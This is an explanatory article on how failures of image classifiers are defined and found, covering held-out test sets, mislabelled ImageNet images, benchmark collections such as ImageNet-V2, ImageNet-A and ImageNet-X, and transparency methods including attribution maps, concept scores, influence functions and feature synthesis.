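# Transparency and testing methods for image classifiers, judged by naturally occurring failures

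## What counts as a failure of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one category from a fixed list. Radiologists have tried classifiers on X-rays, and ecologists use them to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long calculations with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand and that are hard to interpret. Transparency methods are meant to show what a classifier's decision depends on, and people want them partly in the hope that they will expose failures that ordinary testing misses. To judge whether they do, we need to define "failure", because researchers have used the word for several different things.

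### From pixels to a predicted class

The input to a classifier is an array of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score, or logit, for each category. In a teaching example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, the picture has only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get the score for "dog", the classifier multiplies them by the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, sums the products and adds a constant of 3.2, which makes 437.9. The score for "cat", which has its own weights, is −96.8, so "dog" scores higher. A modern network first passes the pixels through many layers that turn them into a list of features, but its last step is usually the same kind of weighted sum plus a constant.

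Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the formula p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where z(c) is the logit for category c and the sum runs over all categories. The category with the highest softmax value is the predicted class, and its value is the softmax confidence.

An imaginary classifier can predict only "cow", "dog" or "boat". For a photograph of a cow in a meadow, it produces the logits 5, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into 95% cow, 5% dog and under 1% boat. For a cow on a beach, it produces 1, 2 and 4, and so predicts "boat" with 84% confidence. High confidence means only that one category scored far above the others on the list, so the prediction can still be wrong. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that deployed systems often accept confident predictions automatically,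 so errors like this pass without warning.

The cow example uses invented numbers, but it is based on a real case. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed the tags that a commercial service returned for three photographs of cows. The service gives each tag its own confidence, so the values need not add up to 1. It tagged cows in an alpine pasture "cow" at 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, the top five tags named no animal: "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside cow, the closest tag was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence, but they also found that a classifier of wild animals made about twice as many errors at camera sites absent from its training data.

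### Training, validation and test data

Developers train a network to recognise cows from examples instead of writing a rule. They collect pictures with the correct answers attached, called labels, and adjust the network's weights until a quantity called the loss is small. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.06 for the meadow photograph above and about 3.2 for the beach photograph. Training computes a small change to each weight that would lower the average loss, makes that change, and repeats this many times.

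The loss depends only on the network's answers, not on how it reached them. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, weights that respond to grass also lower the loss. Grass is then a spurious cue, an image feature that goes with a label in the training data but has no real connection with the class. A footnote in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes a simple version of the problem, in which training pictures always show camels on sand and cows on grass, and the model does well until it is shown a cow on sand. The pixels alone are not enough to determine whether a cue is spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that this takes expertise in the subject, such as a radiologist's knowledge that a hospital's tag in the corner of a hand X-ray has no bearing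 on the patient's age.

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its performance on other images, and they may yield few errors to study. Developers therefore divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for instance by deciding when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it to estimate how often the finished classifier is right. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, put 15% of their images into training, 10% into validation and 75% into testing. They wanted a large supply of errors to examine, though this would be an odd split for building the best possible model.

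These names are not always used so strictly. ImageNet, the field's most common benchmark, has 1,000 categories. Researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 "validation" images, so these images serve as a held-out test set.

### Natural failures and what they are confused with

A naturally occurring failure is an error on an unaltered real image by a model that nobody deliberately damaged, such as misclassifying a photo of a cow on a beach. The definition also assumes that the image's label is correct. Much of the research on transparency methods relaxes one of these three conditions.

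Researchers can plant a defect in a model so that they know the correct diagnosis in advance. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children before puberty, and in other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether this had made the model defective, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and counted how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a model as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it stayed below 10% for every cue and every class.

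Some planted defects look natural. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) took training photographs containing forks and relabelled some of them "cicada". The resulting network sometimes classifies an ordinary photograph of a fork as a cicada. This is still a planted defect, because the researchers changed the training labels. The paper also mentions a natural counterpart in networks trained on ImageNet, which come to associate forks with categories of food without anyone planting the association.

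Other work changes the image rather than the model. An adversarial patch is a small picture computed to push the classifier towards an answer the attacker chose when it is pasted into a scene. Stuck onto the cow in the meadow, it might change the answer to "boat". Artificial noise and blur also alter the image, but without an attacker. The images in the ImageNet-A collection are naturally occurring failures, although they became known as "natural adversarial examples". They are unmodified photographs from the web that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

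The last thing to rule out is a wrong label. If somebody labelled the beach photograph "horse", a classifier that correctly answers "cow" is marked wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the ImageNet validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder. The two snakes look so similar that the annotators confirmed the species only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the images contain objects from more than one category, so a classifier can also be marked wrong for answering "boat" when a picture of a cow beside a boat is labelled "cow". 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any ImageNet category.

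These wrong labels are concentrated among the apparent errors, so they hinder a search for failures more than a uniform 12% of noise would. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the same images and looked at the 1,892 that all of them got wrong according to the original labels. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model named anything present, which is the kind of image a search for failures is meant to find. The shares depend on which corrections are used. Guo also used an older relabelling of ImageNet, and the two sets of corrections agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

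### Detecting, describing and flagging

People use diagnostic methods to show that a model is defective, to describe the kind of image it fails on, or to flag a single image it has misclassified. The first use produces a verdict on the whole model, the second a phrase such as "cows on beaches", and the third a number for the image.

Adebayo and colleagues motivate their work on detecting defects with the example of an engineer who receives a network for spotting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. Learning that something is wrong would help her, even if she could not tell what. But every classifier makes some errors, so calling one defective requires a standard of comparison. In experiments this is usually a set of similar models trained without the defect, which the developer of a new model seldom has.

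When the task is to describe failures, the target is a blind spot, also called an error slice. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of images that share a human-understandable property and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. Johnson and colleagues turned this definition into a test for proposed descriptions. They subtract the model's accuracy on images that fit the description from its accuracy on all images of the same class, and count the description as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold, 20 percentage points in their main analysis. For example, if a classifier recognises 90% of all cows but 60% of cows on beaches, the gap is 30 points, so "cows on beaches" passes.

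Flagging failures requires a failure score, a number that should be higher when the classifier is wrong about an image. The obvious choice is low softmax confidence. A system can then accept the classifier's confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. The usual measure of a failure score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong prediction above a random correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

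An experiment in *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) is good evidence that a method can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Denain and Steinhardt planted backdoors in six ResNet-50 networks, so that a particular pattern of pixels, the trigger, makes the network misbehave. They then compared the pictures that transparency methods produce for these networks with the pictures for twelve normal ones. Caricatures, which synthesise an image of what a layer of the network responds to, differed enough to detect all six backdoored networks, but at most of the layers tested they barely separated images with the trigger from images without it. Integrated gradients, which score the pixels of an image by their contribution to the prediction, picked out the trigger images with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.99 but detected only one of the six networks.

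A method's results on detection and recognition can differ because the two are measured differently. Denain and Steinhardt measured detection by averaging over 50 ordinary test images, and recognition of trigger images by comparing images within one network. If damage to the network slightly changes a method's pictures for every image, the method will do well on detection and badly on recognition. If the damage changes them only when the trigger is present, the method will miss it on ordinary images. Denain and Steinhardt say that real use is harder than either test because an auditor has to anticipate the images on which a model will fail and cannot count on having them.

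An accurate description of a weakness can also be a poor way to flag individual errors. Someone who knows that the classifier recognises only 60% of cows on beaches, and so rejects its answer for every such photograph, discards three right answers for every two wrong ones. Conversely, real errors can suggest a false description. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns the remaining 10% has found real errors, but because they share an obvious theme, a reader would naturally conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. The only way to guard against this is to collect other images that fit the description, whether or not the model got them wrong, and count the errors. Johnson and colleagues did this for the descriptions in their study, using up to 40 matching photographs for each.

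### The validation dilemma

Testing a diagnostic method requires comparing its diagnosis with the right one. Researchers know the right one when they plant the defect themselves, but a planted defect may be unlike anything that arises in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create a very strong link between trigger and answer, so finding it may be much easier than real debugging. Half of Denain and Steinhardt's backdoors involved tampering with a large share of the training data, between 30% and 50%. Plumb and colleagues created blind spots by mislabelling all the training images in a chosen group, and they leave open whether such blind spots resemble natural ones. When they tried to plant blind spots in real photographs, only 65 of 90 trained models acquired every intended one, and any of the models may also have had natural ones.

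Natural failures are real defects, but there is no complete list of them to check against. *HiBug2* (2025) states in an appendix that "error slices have no ground truths". Twenty yes-or-no properties of a photograph, such as whether it shows a beach or was taken at night, define about 3.5 billion groups if each property may be required, excluded or ignored, and nobody knows in advance which twenty properties matter. It is also unclear when two entries on such a list would be the same failure. In a *HiBug2* experiment, additional training to repair one error slice also improved accuracy on slices that overlapped with it, which suggests a shared cause.

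Of the three jobs, the dilemma affects flagging least, because every image in a test set has a label, so the classifier's errors on that set are known, apart from the mislabelled images. It affects description most. If a method proposes "cows on beaches", researchers can gather such photographs and check whether the classifier does worse on them. But nobody can measure the share of an undamaged model's blind spots that the method missed, because that requires knowing how many there are. Researchers who want that figure still rely on groups they know beforehand. For example, the experiments in *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for discovering slices, score each discovered slice by how closely it matches one known in advance.

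## What held-out test sets find and what they miss

The simplest way to look for a classifier's failures is to run it on a held-out test set and inspect the images it gets wrong. This gives an accuracy figure and a set of real errors without using a transparency method. To improve on this, another method has to find failures that the test set misses, or find the same ones with less work.

### The arithmetic of a hidden group

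Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 200 of them taken at night. The classifier gets half of the night photographs right and 96% of the rest, for 100 + 9,408 correct answers and an overall accuracy of 95.1%. If it did as well on the night photographs as on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 96%. A group that makes up a share w of the images lowers overall accuracy by w times the accuracy gap between the group and the rest, which here is 0.02 × 46 points, or 0.9 points. Even if the classifier got every night photograph wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 94.1%.

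The errors themselves are more informative. Of the 492 errors, 100 (about 20%) are night photographs, although such photographs make up only 2% of the images. Someone who looks through the errors will probably notice this. The pattern is harder to see when the shared property is less obvious than darkness, or when the group lies within one category. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per category, so a property shared by 2% of a category's images appears in about one of them.

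Measuring accuracy at night requires enough test photographs that someone has marked as night scenes. For n images and a true accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. At 50% accuracy, that is ±22 points with 20 images and ±10 points with 100. Twenty night photographs are therefore enough to tell 50% accuracy from 96%, but not to confirm a milder weakness. In 20 night images, a classifier that is 86% accurate on such scenes makes 2.8 errors on average and one that is 96% accurate makes 0.8, a difference that chance can easily produce or hide. With 100 images, the averages are 14 and 4.

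A random test set contains 20 examples of a group, on average, if its size is 20 divided by the group's frequency. That is 1,000 images for the night photographs and 20,000 for a group that makes up one image in 1,000. But nearly half of test sets this size would contain fewer than 20 examples by chance. A test set with a 95% chance of containing at least 20 needs a size of about 28 divided by the frequency, which is 1,400 images for the night photographs and 28,000 for the rarer group. For a group that makes up one image in 10,000, it needs 280,000 labelled images, more than five times the size of ImageNet's validation set.

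### Fresh images from the same source

These intervals assume that the test images are a random sample of the images the classifier will be given. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much depends on that assumption by building a new test set, ImageNet-V2, with the same steps that had produced the original. They collected candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidates for a category, and asked them to select the ones that belonged to it. The share of workers who selected a picture is its selection frequency. For each category, they drew ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, for a total of 10,000 pictures.

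Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most ±1 point, so chance does not explain the drop. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If a decade of tuning against the original test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most.

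Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and showed that small changes in how pictures are selected can make them so. They drew two more sets of correctly labelled pictures from the same candidates, favouring those that more workers had selected. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the matched set, 3.2 points below it on one of the additional sets and 2.1 points above it on the other. Accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across three reasonable ways of choosing from the same pool, far more than sampling error could explain.

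Fresh samples are a good check on an accuracy figure. *DINOv3* (2025), the technical report on a vision model from Meta, gives a recent example. The model trails two competitors by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the original validation images but performs about as well on ImageNet-V2. But a lower accuracy is not enough to tell what the extra errors have in common. Recht and colleagues list object size, unusual poses and photo filters as possible factors and leave the question open.

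### Images chosen because a classifier got them wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues searched directly for classifier failures. They considered ImageNet-V2 a mild test and cited a 2020 estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the real accuracy drop on it is below 3.6 percentage points. For their collection, ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They picked categories that nobody should confuse, so a typical error is calling a Persian cat a candle rather than mixing up two breeds of terrier.

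Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. A photograph was removed if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. Each pair of confused categories could then appear at most 15 times, and clear pictures were selected by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, the networks' filtering reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and selection by hand left 80. The whole collection has 7,500 images.

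A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal pictures of the same categories. The graduate students who built the set reached about 90% on it. ResNet-50's score is near zero because of how they chose the images. The failures of other networks are more informative. ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer with a very different design, scored 28.2%. Models that share little except their training data therefore make many of the same errors.

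Newer models have closed most of this gap. The model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) averages 86.6% over a group of ImageNet robustness benchmarks without training on ImageNet's own labels, and DINOv3 comes close to that model on ImageNet-A. A collection of one model's failures therefore goes out of date as models improve. It also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how often such pictures turn up in use. It is still a useful source of real errors, for example when testing failure scores.

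Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and described patterns in them. Classifiers seemed to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. They illustrated some of these patterns with attribution maps but found them by looking through errors, so careful inspection alone can suggest spurious cues. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, they did not check the patterns on other matching images.

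### Labels for pose, background and other factors

Inspecting misclassified images does not scale well, and it does not show how common a property is among the images the classifier gets right. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, therefore had people label all 50,000 validation images. An annotator compared each image with three typical ones from its category, the three that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The annotator ticked which of 16 factors set the image apart, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object in the way, and described the difference in words. The researchers derived one main factor per image from these descriptions.

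For each factor, they calculated an error ratio by dividing the error rate on pictures with that factor by the overall error rate. For the night photographs above, the ratio would be 50% divided by 4.9%, or about 10. Dividing the group's share of the errors, 20%, by its share of all images, 2%, gives the same ratio.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues analysed more than 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses regardless of architecture, amount of training data or training method. Errors were most common when the object had an unusual texture, belonged to an unusual subtype of its category, or was partly hidden. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy overall had just over twice its average error rate on such pictures, so it classified only about two thirds of them correctly. Errors were less common than average on pictures that differed mainly in pose.

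Background made little difference, but the "background" label is too broad to isolate unusual settings, such as a beach for a cow. Annotators ticked it for 71% of the images, since a cow in a different meadow also has a different background from the typical pictures.

Labelled factors can also reveal side effects of a repair that overall accuracy would not show. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on randomly recoloured pictures, the networks became more robust to changes in colour and darkness but more sensitive to pose.

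The list of factors is fixed, and some factors have very few images. Pose is the main factor in 15,031 pictures, but unusual brightness is the main factor in only 45 and the presence of several objects in only 41. With 41 pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is ±12 points. The test also misses any group that nobody thought to put on the list, which is why other researchers search for slices automatically. According to an earlier relabelling of ImageNet, the original labels are least accurate on the same factors on which the models do worst. Some of the failures that the 2,200 models seem to share may therefore be errors in the labels.

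### How many of the errors are real

Volkov and colleagues counted about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set as wrong. They trained seven annotators, gave them related categories together so they could compare them, and had them revise category definitions that did not fit the pictures. For each image, the annotators drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight. They could consult an object detector's suggestions and another model's 20 most likely categories, which may have influenced their choices. None of the annotators was a wildlife expert.

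Other ways of checking the labels give different error rates. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, cite a rate of just over 5.8%, for which an algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked only those. In the 2020 relabelling known as ReaL, raters accepted or rejected categories that several models had proposed. Guo counts 15.7% of the labels as wrong by that standard.

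The share of wrong labels is much higher among a classifier's apparent errors. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers misclassify. Stronger models make fewer real errors, so label problems account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Peychev and colleagues describe a study by Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) in which a panel of experts reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was right, the picture was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

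Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. Their program first filters out answers that name an overlapping category, such as "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", and then answers that name another object in the picture. Next it filters out confusions between very similar categories, followed by a few other explicable errors. It counts the rest as severe failures. Missing labels for additional objects alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. The share of severe failures fell quickly as accuracy rose, so people reviewing a more accurate classifier have to discard more of its listed errors to find one worth explaining.

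Collections of failures vary in how many wrong labels they contain. Of the 726 ImageNet-V2 pictures that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 67% had wrong labels, although Recht and colleagues had reviewed the set by hand. ImageNet-A has proportionally fewer. Guo had one person check 200 of its images, of which 140 were clear enough to judge, and 10% of those were mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's own validation pictures, without any selection by hand, 24% of those that passed had wrong labels. The two sets of pictures come from different sources, but the gap suggests that the graduate students' months of sorting ImageNet-A were worthwhile. Such checks would be hard to leave to AI for now, because two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed on only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human checker found.

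### Cues that training and test images share

Wrong labels can also hide failures. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, scores 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on the corrected ones, leaving out images with no ImageNet object, but the two sets of correct answers are quite different. EVA-02 gives about 43,940 correct answers by the original labels. At most 42,570 of these can come from images whose original label was correct, so EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled images. The new annotators may be wrong about some of these images. But ImageNet's training labels come from the same process as its test labels, so a network that learns their systematic mistakes gets credit for them on the test.

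The same goes for any pattern the two sets share. If every cow in a collection stands on grass and no other picture shows grass, a random split puts that pattern in both the training and test images. A classifier that recognises cows and one that recognises only grass will then give the same answer on every test image. Their accuracy will be identical, overall and within every possible subgroup, and a larger test set from the same collection would not distinguish them. If 2% of the cows stand elsewhere, the test set does contain pictures that can distinguish the classifiers, but they form a small hidden group like the night photographs.

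Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, mention a skin cancer classifier that did well on its test data by relying on rulers, which dermatologists place in the picture when they already suspect cancer. In their own study, they looked for cues that no person would think of, using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. Starting from a full picture, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51) were left.

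A network called ResNet-20 classified test pictures reduced to the selected 5% of their pixels with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for full pictures. Four people who tried the task on pictures reduced in this way averaged 19%. When Carter and colleagues chose the 5% at random, the network did no better than guessing. New networks trained only on the selected pixels also reached 92.5% on test pictures reduced in the same way. On ImageNet, a network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.5% for a network of the same design on full pictures. The pixels that sufficed for a confident answer were often near the edge of the picture. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo.

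The result for the retrained networks is less striking than it looks because the network that selected the pixels had seen the whole picture. The positions of the surviving pixels can therefore encode its answer, and a new network can learn to use that code. Networks trained on full pictures had no chance to learn it, and they classified pixels selected by another network with only 26% to 29% accuracy. Random pixels cannot carry such a code, yet networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing. Scattered pixels therefore hold a good deal of information about the category.

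It is also a separate question whether a network relies on these pixels when the rest of the picture is present. Carter and colleagues offer some evidence that this issue is relevant to real errors. When a network misclassified a picture, it needed fewer pixels to maintain its classification than when it got a picture right, even though it was less confident about the pictures it misclassified. This is a difference between averages and does not identify the cue behind any particular error.

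The position and size of objects are a more familiar kind of shared cue. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that in most ImageNet categories the object sits near the centre and fills about half the picture. To break this pattern, they cut the object out of each validation picture along its bounding box and filled the gap with an image-editing program. They then pasted the object, at a chosen size, into the centre or top right corner of either its own background or one from another picture. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on the ordinary validation images.

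| Size of object in a picture 224 pixels wide | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Shrinking an object removes detail, and a pasted rectangle looks unnatural, so part of the fall in accuracy from 76.1% is not due to cues. But both problems are the same for either background, and accuracy is still about 30 points lower on a random background when the object is at its smallest size and in the centre. Position matters much less. The errors are not naturally occurring failures because the pictures are composites, but they suggest looking for such failures among photos of small objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

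Fatima and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). It scored 80.3% on the ordinary validation images, four points more than the plain version, but 20.0% on medium-sized objects in the corner of a random background, where the plain version scored 27.4%. A developer who chose between the two networks by held-out accuracy would pick the one that does worse on those pictures.

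## How transparency methods work and how they are usually validated

A held-out test set shows which answers are wrong but not why, and it cannot expose a classifier's reliance on a cue that the training and test images share. Besides the classifier's answers, transparency methods use its weights, internal activity or training data. Their outputs range from a coloured overlay on one photograph to a catalogue of thousands of internal features. Researchers usually judge these outputs by their faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, rather than by whether the explanation leads anyone to a failure.

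### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of one picture by its contribution to one prediction. The simplest map is the input gradient, which gives the change in a category's score per unit of change in each pixel. For the four-pixel classifier from the Stanford course, the gradient of the "dog" score is the list of weights. Multiplying each weight by its pixel's value gives contributions of 84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0. These contributions and the constant add up to the score of 437.9, so the explanation is exact for this classifier.

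A deep network is not a single weighted sum, and its gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, although the input accounts for the entire output.

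Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture, usually a black one, to the actual picture:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x(i) dα

Here x(i) is the value of pixel i, b(i) is its value in the baseline, F is the category's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual picture.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 3 and 1, and the score for "cow" is their sum, capped at 1. The baseline is 0 for both. A quarter of the way along the line from the baseline to the picture, the pixels are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score reaches its cap. The gradient for each pixel is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the plain gradient at the picture is 0 for both pixels, but the average along the line is 0.25. The first pixel's attribution is therefore 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the second's is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The two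 attributions add up to 1, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The choice of baseline affects the scores. A pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, the black patches of a cow therefore score zero, however much the classifier relies on them.

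Other reasonable rules for dividing credit give different answers. If the score is the smaller of two pixel values, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the pixel with value 1. A rival method, which raises the pixels from the baseline one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, gives each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, though they prove that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that proofs like this fix the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance. Such proofs cannot establish that a particular map of a photograph is the right one.

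Guided backpropagation changes how the program calculates the gradient. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. To find a gradient, the program works backwards from the score to the pixels and blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the gradient itself is negative. The resulting maps are crisp but not specific to a category. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost the same for a photograph of a cat and a dog.

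Their own method, Grad-CAM, scores regions instead of pixels. The layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by how much it raises the category's logit, and adds them up:

weight(k) = average over all cells of ∂y/∂A(k)

map = ReLU(Σ weight(k) × A(k))

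A(k) is the k-th feature map and y is the logit. The ReLU removes regions that count against the category. In VGG-16, an older standard network, the map is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. This resolution can separate a cow from the sky, but not a hoof from the surrounding grass. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the coarse map by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation.

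### Concept scores

A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a property that people can name, such as stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user first collects pictures that show the concept, and 30 from a search engine were enough for some of the paper's experiments. A program runs these pictures and a set of random ones through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen layer produces. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

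The program then takes many pictures of one category, such as zebras, and calculates for each how the "zebra" logit would respond if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, h is the part of the network that turns activations into the logit, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which S(x) is positive. If moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the logit for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9.

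Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The huskies could be a spurious cue, since the dogs are not part of the sled.

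The score counts only the sign of a concept's effect on the logit, not its size, so a concept that raises the logit slightly in every picture scores 1, the same as a concept that determines the answer. The vector can also capture something other than the concept the user named. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector had evidently captured something about suits or ties.

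### Influential training examples

A prediction also depends on the pictures the network learned from. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the loss on one test picture would change if a given training picture had been left out. Retraining the network without each picture in turn would answer this, but ImageNet has 1.2 million training pictures. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished network:

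I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training picture with its label, t is the test picture with its label, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it reflects how strongly the other training pictures constrain the weights. Where they constrain the weights only weakly, a single picture can change the weights a lot. If I is positive, giving z more weight would raise the loss on the test picture, so z harms that prediction. Removing z from a training set of n pictures changes the test loss by about −I/n.

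A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so H would have more than 600 trillion entries. Programs therefore estimate the required product without constructing the full matrix.

Another known problem with the rankings is that the same odd or mislabelled training pictures tend to come out on top for many different test pictures. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, connect their unsatisfactory results from influence functions to this problem. They prefer a simpler score that compares the directions of the two loss gradients and ignores their lengths. When their network mistook a sheep for a dog, this score picked out two harmful training pictures, one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep. An attribution map of the second picture highlighted the dog.

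### Feature synthesis

Feature synthesis constructs a new picture instead of annotating an existing one. In activation maximisation, a program starts from random noise and edits it to raise a chosen number inside the network, such as the "cow" logit. It calculates how each pixel would have to change to do this, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats the process hundreds of times. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise, so programs add penalties and random shifts that favour more natural pictures.

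A caricature uses the same procedure but starts from a real picture x and a chosen layer f. It is the picture x′ that maximises the inner product f(x′) · f(x), which multiplies matching activations and adds up the results. The product is largest when x′ strongly activates whatever x activates, so the caricature exaggerates what the layer responds to in x. Denain and Steinhardt ran 512 optimisation steps for each caricature.

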